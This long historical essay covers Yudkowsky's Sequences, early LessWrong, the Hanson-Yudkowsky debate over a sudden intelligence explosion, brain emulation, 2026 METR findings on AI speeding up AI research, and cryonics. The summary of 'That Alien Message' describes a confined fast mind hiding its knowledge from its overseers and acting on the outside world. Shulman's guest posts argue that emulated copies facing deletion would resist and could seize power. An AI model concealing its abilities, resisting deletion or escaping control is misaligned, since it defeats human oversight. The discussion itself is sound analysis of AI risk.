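The current probability of a hypothesis is an average of what it would become if E turned up and what it would become if E didn't. If seeing E would raise it, then not seeing E has to lower it. Yudkowsky's example is Earl Warren, California's attorney general in 1942. Warren told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested that they were saving their efforts for a coordinated attack. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least weak evidence against one. Likewise, if people who worry about AI would treat an AI's bad behaviour as a warning, they have to treat good behaviour as at least slight reassurance.

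Another essay distinguishes rationality from rationalisation. In its example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and only one contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above it with the best arguments available. The arguments may be excellent, but they didn't influence the conclusion, so it is only as reliable as the owner's reason for hiring someone to write it. Most people at times choose a conclusion first and then argue themselves into it, which is the self-deception that interested Hanson.

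The next series, in logical order, is about words. In its example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience of hearing, but they expect the same things to happen in the forest. Yudkowsky suggests banning the disputed word and having each person say what they mean without it. The exercise is also useful for AI, because people can argue for hours about whether a machine is "really" intelligent without disagreeing about anything it will do.

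The essays on reductionism discuss how ordinary objects relate to physics. An engineer uses one model for an aeroplane's wing and another for the airflow, while physics describes both as particles and fields. Yudkowsky held that the different levels of description belong to people's models, and that the world itself has only the lowest level. If so, a mind is made of parts that are not minds, and a computer could in principle do whatever those parts do. He also used the physics of identical particles to argue that a person's identity cannot depend on having the same atoms, an argument that later mattered to cryonics and uploading.

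From mid-2008, Yudkowsky wrote about morality and value, and then about what a good future would be like. LessWrong's *2009 articles summaries* describes one of these essays, in which he worries that life after a successful Singularity might contain no stories worth telling, since stories in which nothing goes wrong are painful to read. He saved the last series, about how rationalists could organise themselves, for LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* page lists the series' opening posts, including "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate".

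### Many-worlds as a test

In the spring of 2008, Yudkowsky interrupted the essays on reductionism with a long series on quantum physics. In it, he concluded that the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, is clearly correct.

Quantum mechanics represents a system with a wave function, which covers all the system's possible states and changes smoothly according to an equation. Textbooks usually add a second rule, that measuring the system makes the wave function "collapse" at random to a single outcome. Everett dropped the second rule. Under the equation alone, the measuring device and the person reading it also end up in a combination of states, one for each outcome. These branches stop affecting each other for practical purposes, so the person in each branch sees a single result.

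Many-worlds and collapse predict the same results for every experiment that anyone can currently do, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the comparison depends on the prior. Yudkowsky used a prior that favours simpler laws, in which each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its probability. If collapse took ten extra bits to state, many-worlds would be favoured by 1,024 to 1. Under this prior, the number of worlds doesn't count against many-worlds, because the penalty depends on the length of the law and not on how much it produces. He also argued that collapse would be unlike anything else in fundamental physics, since it would be random, discontinuous and faster than light.

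Yudkowsky chose the subject because he thought scientists' usual standards gave the wrong answer there. Under those standards, a physicist should wait for an experiment that distinguishes the two theories, whereas a Bayesian should already favour the simpler one. He wanted readers to be able to reach an unpopular conclusion without an experiment to settle the question, because he did not expect anyone to survive testing a badly designed superintelligence.

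Physicists do not agree on the answer, which is an obvious problem with using this as a test. Many-worlds has to explain why experimenters see outcomes with the frequencies that quantum mechanics predicts, even though every outcome occurs. If that requires an extra assumption, the theory loses some or all of its advantage in simplicity. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part was unsolved but still treated the question as settled. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented their recorded debate about many-worlds and the Singularity, and told a hostile commenter that he considered the questions important.

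If only the teacher is sure of the answer, the test cannot distinguish a student who reasons well from one who agrees with the teacher. Critics said that accepting many-worlds had become a sign of membership. On Econlib, Bryan Caplan raised a more general worry, that people at Overcoming Bias meetups probably enjoyed their shared quest and looked down on those who embrace bias. He replied that a group can also use social pressure against bias. He and his colleagues at George Mason had a lunchtime norm of "bet or change your mind", and thought less of anyone who did neither. The norm works well for questions like who will win an election, but nobody knows how to settle a bet on many-worlds.

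The community's surveys contain evidence for both sides. In the *2011 Survey Results*, respondents gave many-worlds an average probability of 56.5%, with a median of 65%. Estimates were higher among members with more karma, those who had read more of the Sequences and those who had been in the community longer. The *2014 Survey Results* reported an average of 47.6% and a median of 50%. It also described an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor", meaning that the same people tended to believe in many-worlds, cryonics and the institute's mission.

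The links were weak, though. The correlation between belief in many-worlds and support for the mission was 0.263, so each accounted for about 7% of the variation in the other. Half of the respondents in 2014 thought many-worlds had no more than an even chance of being true, which suggests that believing it was not a condition of membership. In 2011, committed members were less confident than newcomers that cryonics would work, although they were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. Some conformity is still likely. People who had read the arguments for many-worlds would believe it more often whether the arguments were good or merely came from someone they admired, and a survey cannot show which was the reason.

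### Evolution as an optimiser without a mind

Many readers came to the AI argument through the essays on evolution. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a summary of part of the book edition, connects these essays to Yudkowsky's observation that people who had just heard of friendly AI would quickly propose an "amazingly simple utility function" and consider the problem solved. The essays were meant to show what strong optimisation for a simple goal produces.

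*An Alien God* (2007) begins with the appearance of purpose in nature. A rabbit has legs for running and a fox has jaws for tearing, and before Darwin, people reasonably inferred a designer. But a sensible engineer would not build a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Foxes and rabbits make sense only if no single designer is responsible. Each species has its own process of selection, and these processes work against each other. LessWrong's *Evolution as alien god* compares the result to a god that is tremendously powerful, "unbelievably stupid, ridiculously slow, and utterly uncaring".

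This was the optimisation process that Yudkowsky had identified in 2002, now with an example that everyone accepted. Natural selection has produced eyes and brains without wanting or understanding anything, so good design does not require good intentions. It also doesn't favour solutions that people find attractive. Some twentieth-century biologists expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding, so as not to exhaust their prey. When Michael Wade bred beetles by selecting the groups that stayed small, Yudkowsky reports, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. (The cannibalism is hard to find in the paper he cites for it.)

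The later AI argument relies even more on what evolution did to people. Natural selection favored only the spread of genes, yet it produced humans who want sex, friendship and music, and who use contraception. Learning about evolution has not made them want as many descendants as possible. By analogy, an AI might fully understand what its makers intended and not care. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the attitude behind this argument "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, and uses Yudkowsky as his example.

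The analogy is limited because natural selection acts on genes and provides no way to inspect a brain or correct one that has developed the wrong goals. Human developers choose what an AI learns from and can examine and retrain it. This makes them more likely to get the goals right than evolution was, but they may still not notice a wrong goal in time.

### How much a fast thinker can infer

"That Alien Message" (2008) is a short story accompanied by an argument. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and one night stars begin to change in brightness, one at a time. The timing makes sense only from Earth, so people conclude that somebody must be sending a message. They slowly work out that the flashes encode pictures of another universe, and that humanity is living in a simulation on somebody's computer. The beings outside think far more slowly, so humanity has years to study each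 new picture. It infers the physics of the outer universe from very little data, conceals how much it knows, and eventually uses that knowledge to act on the world outside.

The reader sides with the humans, then discovers that the humans have been in the AI's position. Vinge's 1993 paper made a similar comparison to prisoners with slow jailers, but Yudkowsky put more emphasis on how little information the prisoners would need. A mind running at a million times human speed would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and an hour's wait for a reply would feel like more than a century. Such a mind would still learn about the world if it were confined to a computer with a narrow connection to the outside.

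Yudkowsky went further, claiming that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. This is much harder to defend. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, and a webcam can resolve perhaps one part in a thousand. Three frames could not favour relativity over Newton's theory, and they would also fit a vast number of other theories. A fast thinker wastes less of its data than people do, but it can't extract information the data do not contain. The humans in the story have an easier task because somebody is deliberately sending them a message. The practical warning doesn't depend on the claim about the apple, because an AI with access to the internet would have far more data than three frames.

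### Why a partly specified wish fails

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user experiences only the run in which the outcome happened. In the example, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device cannot interpret language, so the user points it at her photograph and sets it to quickly increase the distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and her body flies out of the building.

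The user could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. If the next wish rules out injuries, the device might still sacrifice the firefighters, or leave her safe but unable to remember her family. Every added condition leaves something out, because the user cares about many things and has mentioned only a few. The Outcome Pump has an emergency regret button and avoids outcomes in which somebody presses it. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, which satisfies the device's rule as well as a happy outcome would.

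People rarely have this trouble with each other. A firefighter who hears "get my mother out" shares nearly all of the speaker's values, so the explosion never comes to mind as an option. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful genie is safe only if it already wants what the user ought to wish for, which is roughly what *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had proposed that an AI work out. He allowed that a wish could also be safe if the genie was too weak or stupid to do much harm.

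In "Value is Fragile" (January 2009), he extended the argument to the whole future. An AI with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, and most people would consider that future nearly worthless. He compared this to dialing nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended person.

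The example shows that some values matter this much, not that all do. An AI that lacked people's taste for spicy food would leave most of the future intact. Still, a designer who doesn't know which omissions are disastrous has reason to worry. The essays also assume that programmers must spell out values for a machine that starts with none. Neural networks trained on human writing later made this assumption much less natural.

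### LessWrong opens

By early 2009, Yudkowsky had written most of what he wanted to say, and he wanted a site where readers could write too. The plan was to adapt Reddit's source code, let readers post and vote, and have editors promote the best posts to Overcoming Bias. He told one persistent critic that he looked forward to voting down the critic's comments instead of deleting them.

A test version opened in late February. The cryonics site Biostasis announced it in a notice headed *Less wrong*, so at least some of the transhumanist audience heard about it at once. According to the launch notice, quoted in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, only administrators could post at first. From 5 March, anyone with more than 20 points of "karma", the total of other users' votes on their contributions, could publish. Accounts that put the founding in early March, such as the EA Forum's,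 are probably counting from that date. The plan to promote posts to Overcoming Bias did not last. According to that blog's *About* page, Hanson made it his own wide-ranging blog after Yudkowsky left.

In *And say no more of it*, dated 9 February 2009 on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, Yudkowsky announced that the site would open with a "two-month moratorium" on friendly AI, the Singularity and the intelligence explosion. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* page, the moratorium ran until the end of April and covered the singularity and artificial general intelligence. Members also started calling the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

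One reason was that he had been writing too much about the Singularity, for which he apologised to readers who had no interest in it. He also wanted the site to attract a wider audience, and he thought that friendly AI had a bad effect on people's motivation. Someone who hands out flyers for rationality can feel that the flyers do some good by themselves, but the same work seems trivial if it is only a distant step towards building an AI. In the long run, he wanted friendly AI to be one cause among several on the site, and he warned that people who steered every conversation towards their own cause should expect to lose karma.

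Some readers were disappointed. One wrote that they had been following for only two months, had come for the Singularity and AI, and wanted those topics back. Others welcomed the change, and a commenter later reminded an author that LessWrong had succeeded Overcoming Bias, not SL4. The site also discouraged arguments about current politics. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, "Politics is the Mind-Killer" says that people treat arguments as soldiers and feel that criticising their own side's arguments is treason. Writers who needed a political example were supposed to take one from the distant past.

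### Voting and its effects

Posting grew faster than Yudkowsky had hoped. In *Less Wrong: Progress Report* (spring 2009), he counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles, and 100 of those articles had appeared since 5 March. He thought voting had improved the discussion because readers now saw a highly intelligent comment first and the best reply just below it.

A user called Marshall, who had deleted his account after repeated downvotes, answered that the first comment was just as likely to be "runaway conformity". Yudkowsky suspected him of collecting karma by posting many comments, since an early version of the software gave a point for each one. Marshall denied it and said Yudkowsky had told others to downvote him for being vague.

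Another commenter defended the voting, saying that members reward well-argued dissent and that people who complain of groupthink have usually argued badly. But the same commenter expected members to ignore or mildly reward a bad argument for the popular view and to vote down a bad argument against it "viciously". This gives members an incentive to agree, particularly newcomers who don't yet write well. Yudkowsky suggested separate buttons for agreement and quality, which the site introduced in 2022. In the meantime, one member wrote a browser extension that hid authors' names and scores so that readers could judge a comment before learning what others thought of it.

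Regular members also expected newcomers to know the Sequences. The 2011 and 2014 surveys, which had 1,090 and 1,503 respondents, each included a question about how much of the Sequences people had read.

| Share of the Sequences read | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| A quick glance (2011) or less than a quarter (2014) | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| About a quarter | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| About half | 15.5% | 13.9% |
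| About three quarters | 15.3% | 16.1% |
| All or almost all | 23.2% | 28.4% |

Only a minority of survey respondents had finished the Sequences, and the share among all visitors was presumably lower, since respondents were committed enough to fill in a long questionnaire. In 2011, more respondents had been around since Overcoming Bias (27.7%) than had read almost all of the Sequences. But more than half in each survey had read at least half of them, and the whole work is longer than most textbooks. When the 2014 survey asked for favourite posts, respondents named "An Alien God" most often, although it got only 11 mentions.

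## 2008 to 2013: the debate over a sudden intelligence explosion and brain emulation

In late 2008, shortly before LessWrong opened, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about what would happen once an AI could improve its own design. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pass the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson also expected machine intelligence to change the world enormously, but he thought growth came from many innovations that people copy, sell and build on, so the gains would spread across the economy.

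In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. Thousands of blog readers followed the argument at the time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That essay illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led over decades to the steam engine and then the railway, as each invention gave people a new starting point.

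### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks an investor for money. It has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that the chance was even that large.

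The nearest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, a small team of AIs taking over the world was any more likely.

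Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had left out the most important part, the ordinary human brains that did the team's thinking. Better tools did not make those brains any better at inventing tools. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would improve its ability to make further improvements.

Yudkowsky compared this to the origin of life. For nine billion years, a star that burned longer than its neighbours had no effect on how long the next star burned, so improvements did not accumulate. Then a molecule began copying itself with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and their descendants started from that improvement. An observer who had only seen stars could not have predicted this by extending a trend. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of human brains, which routinely find better solutions than the evolution of whole species does.

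Hanson agreed that some innovations had produced a single winner. For example, the form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. But farming and industry had produced much less inequality, and he thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if the first to arrive can seize something valuable with little effort. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other, if they share standards, or if they need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the addition and did not see why AIs would gain more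 from past successes than human tool-builders do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what an AI would need to be intelligent. Hanson admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought a capable mind must know an enormous number of things. Such knowledge takes time to collect, and its owners can trade it. Yudkowsky thought the mind's design mattered more, and he doubted that AIs with different designs could easily swap what they had learned.

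Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%. That gap is smaller than one might expect from such a long debate. Both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to appear within a century, and both wanted someone to work on making it friendly.

### Hanson's growth modes

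Hanson based his forecast on the history of economic growth, which he divided into long periods of steady growth separated by rare, sudden accelerations. The doubling times below come from curves he had fitted in 2000. They are for brain size in animals and for human population or output in the later periods.

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
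| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 6.3 years | 140 times |

If another transition of similar size comes, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson himself forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, with a changeover lasting a few years at most. His fitted curve settles towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the actual world economy takes about 20 years to double. Applied to 20 years, the same speed-ups give a doubling time of one to two months.

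Such an economy would be about as strange as anything Yudkowsky predicted, so calling Hanson the sceptic in this debate is misleading. He expected explosive growth, but across the economy as a whole.

Three ratios are a small sample, and the first compares brain size with population. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a trend may not hold when its causes change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, depends on engineers who think at human speed, so it would be a poor guide to the pace of progress if minds running a million times faster took over the work. His own method, which he called the "weak inside view", was to picture the causes at work and draw only rough conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. He could say that progress should speed up, but not by how much. He admitted that he had never thought of checking his theory against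 historical growth rates until Hanson suggested it at a conference in Oxford.

Hanson preferred concepts that economists had used on many problems, and thought Yudkowsky was relying on ones he had invented. People easily become overconfident in a theory that has never been tested against data. But Hanson's method also has a weakness, because it uses a human-run economy as the model for one that humans might not run. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the probability of a break at between a quarter and a half.

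### When returns explode or fizzle

A simple equation separates growth that runs away from growth that slows down. Let I be an AI's ability to do AI research, starting at 1. Suppose each doubling of I makes research 2^a times faster, and also makes further improvements 2^b times harder to find, since the easy ones go first. Then, with c as the starting rate:

growth rate of I = c × I^(a − b)

Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before it. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

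| | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| a = b | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would take only 41 months. A real machine would reach physical limits before its ability became infinite, but those limits could be far above human level. In the bottom row, improvement never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to surprise anyone.

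Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would almost certainly either peter out or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns to offset the compounding gains exactly. He liked to cite the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out.

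This is a good argument about where the process ends up, but it doesn't establish how fast it gets there. If a exceeds b by only 0.1, the equation still gives an explosion, but it takes 15 years, plenty of time for competitors to notice.

The equation also doesn't specify whether I measures the ability of one AI in one laboratory or that of the entire industry, with thousands of firms buying improvements from each other. Hanson could have accepted the top row for the industry. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether the loop would close inside a single project.

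LessWrong's readers mostly preferred Yudkowsky's account of the Singularity to Hanson's. In the site's 2009 survey, 114 of the 166 respondents had a view on the question, and 85 of them (74.6%) chose Yudkowsky's account, while 29 chose Hanson's. The respondents were a sympathetic audience for Yudkowsky, since they had joined the site he founded and had read slightly more of his posts than of Hanson's.

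The two debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, without settling the matter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the dispute in terms economists could use. He thought the central question was the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers. He discussed evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs, and proposed that each side write down its return curves so that they could check them against history and rule some out.

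One of Yudkowsky's examples was the brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging them once the energy needed for extra tissue outweighs its benefit. Yet the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that the benefit of additional brain tissue had been rising, presumably because the wiring was improving. He warned against treating the growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

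The evidence also fits an explanation closer to Hanson's view. A larger brain is more useful to someone who can learn from others, so the advantage of larger brains may have grown because there was more culture to absorb. In that case, the advantage came partly from sharing, and a mind working alone might not gain it.

### How to emulate a brain

Hanson guessed that machine intelligence would first arrive through whole brain emulation, in two to six decades. The most detailed plan at the time was Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report of about 130 pages that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Hanson took part in the workshop and later announced the report on Overcoming Bias.

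The procedure has three stages. First, technicians scan a brain by preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them through a microscope. Next, software uses the images to trace each nerve cell from slice to slice, find the synapses where cells connect, and estimate the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain without any input would not behave normally.

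Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an emulation, which reproduces the internal workings of a system, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the results. They required an emulation of a person to stay within the range of things the person might have done, but not to predict what the person would do next. Even three nerve cells can behave chaotically, so tiny differences would soon cause the emulation and the person to behave differently.

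They also thought engineers could copy a brain without understanding how its parts add up to thought. The engineers would need a complete record of the parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This made emulation attractive to people who doubted that anyone would work out the principles of intelligence soon. It also gave them a way to measure progress, which AI researchers lacked.

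Nobody knew how much detail the record had to contain, and the computing power needed depends heavily on the level of detail. The roadmap estimated the computing power needed for each level and the year in which a million-dollar computer might provide it.

| What the model represents | Calculations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of nerve cells | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Individual cells sending signals | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
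| Electrical activity within each cell | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Workshop participants tended to think the answer lay between the second and fourth rows, which differ by a factor of ten million. Even the second row is 100,000 times higher than Moravec's estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain. The dates proved optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to officially pass 10¹⁸ calculations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

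### An economy of copied workers

Hanson cared more about what copying would do to wages than about immortality. It takes about twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but a computer could copy an emulated engineer as easily as any other file. The workforce could then grow as fast as factories built computers. This explains how an economy could double in weeks, which the table of growth modes alone does not.

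Suppose a human engineer earns $60 an hour and an emulated one costs $20 an hour to run. Employers will keep ordering copies as long as each brings in more than it costs, and competition will push the wage towards $20, which is just enough to pay for a copy's hardware. If computers then halve in price, the wage will fall towards $10. Humans who live on their wages will lose their income, while those who own land, or shares in firms that make computers, could become very rich.

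In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", Hanson considered emulated workers who copy themselves for an afternoon's job and end the copy when the job is done. He thought many emulations would accept this, because the copy would otherwise never have existed. Shulman was more worried in his guest posts. He argued that a copy facing deletion has a strong reason to resist, and that a thousand copies of the same person share goals and trust each other in a way that ordinary rebels or business partners do not. Such a group could also seize power, so emulation could produce the single winner that Hanson considered unlikely.

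How suddenly all this began would depend on which technology was ready last. If computing power came last, the first emulations would be slow and expensive, and everyone would see them coming. But if the model of the nerve cell came last, powerful computers would already be cheap, so the first team to succeed could run thousands of copies at once.

People who worried about AI disagreed about whether to hope for emulation. Its great advantage was that an emulated person would begin with human values, so nobody would have to specify them in code. Careful researchers, once emulated, could also copy themselves and run faster, giving them more time to work on friendly AI.

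There were two serious objections. The first was that the research might produce a brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom listed brain-inspired engineering based on partial results among the benefits of the field, but there would be no reason to expect a machine that used some of the brain's methods, without copying a particular person, to share that person's values. The second was that emulation might only postpone the problem. Emulated programmers running at high speed could also build a superhuman AI, and everyone else would have less time to react. Yudkowsky thought designed AI was more likely than emulation to come first.

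### Brain emulation by 2026

He was right about the order. For nearly four decades, scientists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. The most advanced simulation reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it cannot learn because its synapse strengths are fixed, and it does not represent any particular worm. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells. The following year, a large American project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has about 500 times that volume and a human brain over a million times, and nobody has mapped either in this detail.

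The worm is a problem for the view that a map of a brain's connections is enough to emulate it. A scan records which cells connect at one moment, but not how those connections change over hours or days as the animal learns. Researchers cannot easily observe the changes, because the most detailed imaging methods destroy the tissue. The worm does not refute the 2008 roadmap, which said that an emulation also needs rules for how those connections change. But finding the rules may be at least as hard as making the map.

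In an article accompanying a 2025 survey of the field, Max Schons estimated that a first convincing emulation of a mouse brain might come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and that a human one might come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He thought the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. The late 2040s fall within Hanson's range of two to six decades from 2008.

His economic predictions are further from coming true. Running an emulated person on current chips would probably cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, more than any employer would pay for an engineer. His reasoning about copied labour applies much better to AI systems, which companies already run in large numbers at once.

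### AI research speeds itself up

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that the use of AI explained much of the speedup.

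*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check the main reasons for that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

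A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training, and the AI tools speed up only the software. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and s is the speed-up in software:

0.5 + 0.5 × s = 2, so s = 3

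Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments matter as much as labour, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to software, or ninefold. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, which raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

Hanson and Yudkowsky can both claim some support from this. Researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress because other inputs hold them back, as Hanson would have predicted. In Yudkowsky's favor, the loop exists, it operates inside a single company, and its effect seems to be growing. In the equation above, steady growth means a equals b, so a growth rate that rises while other inputs grow as before suggests that a is larger. One year of data cannot rule out a one-time gain from good coding tools, but METR looked for bottlenecks that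 would stop the acceleration and found none.

Forecasters reacted strongly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give arrival dates for the automated researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods do not independently confirm METR's estimate, since several of them use it as an input.

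Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since the companies had been saying similar things for months. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the current name for the process that Good described.)

AI's abilities are still uneven, which matters for the forecast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest tests of public models and warn that progress is also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks leading models could complete in METR's original tests doubled every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The new tests also include tasks that require judgement. In one,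 models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If people still have to choose what to investigate, they will limit the speed of the loop however quickly the AI writes code. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

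Yudkowsky's 2008 predictions have held up better than Hanson's on which technology would come first and on AI contributing to its own improvement. Hanson had accepted the view of older AI researchers that success was many decades away, which now looks wrong. But Yudkowsky was also surprised that AI became capable and general as early as it did. The systems came from companies that spent billions of dollars on computers and trained on an enormous amount of human writing, not from a small team with a clever design. This fits Hanson's belief in the importance of knowledge, though he had hoped people would enter it by hand.

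Hanson has also been right so far that no project would suddenly leave the others behind. Several companies sell models of broadly similar ability, and these have improved over years, with the public using each generation. However, the world economy shows no sign of doubling in weeks.

The debate about a single winner is still open, because the companies have only recently begun to automate their own research. One of Hanson's conditions is how easily competitors can learn from each other, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an automated researcher, which would narrow a leader's advantage. But the leading companies also use stronger models internally than the ones they release, and METR quotes Anthropic as saying it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The more of this the companies keep secret,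 the weaker Hanson's main reason for expecting the gains to spread becomes.

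## 2008 to 2014: the case for cryonics and how many signed up

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent most of December 2008 disagreeing about AI, but on the 12th each published a post urging readers to sign up for cryonics. Both posts appear in a postscript to the book of their debate. In *We Agree*, Hanson wrote that he was sceptical of most medicine, because people who get more of it don't seem to be healthier on average, but that he would heartily endorse cryonics.

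### Death as lost information

Doctors declare someone dead when the heart has stopped and they cannot restart it. Whether they can depends on the equipment available, so a patient who was beyond help in 1900 might survive today. Cryonicists prefer a standard that doesn't change with the technology available. They say a person dies when the brain is so badly damaged that no technology, however advanced, could work out how its cells were originally arranged, and they call this information-theoretic death. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Will Cryonics Work?*, treats cryonics as a race in which the patient lives if medicine able to revive them arrives before the information is lost.

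Yudkowsky (2008), in *You Only Live Twice*, compared the brain to a hard drive. Writing zeros over a drive stops a computer from reading the old data, but he thought a specialist with the right microscope could still recover it, and that anyone who wanted to be certain of erasing it should burn the drive. He argued that filling a person with antifreeze and slowly cooling them is much gentler. A commenter replied that the claim about hard drives is mostly untrue, since a microscope can't show the order in which the old data were written. Information can still survive after a brain or a drive stops working, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it survives freezing.

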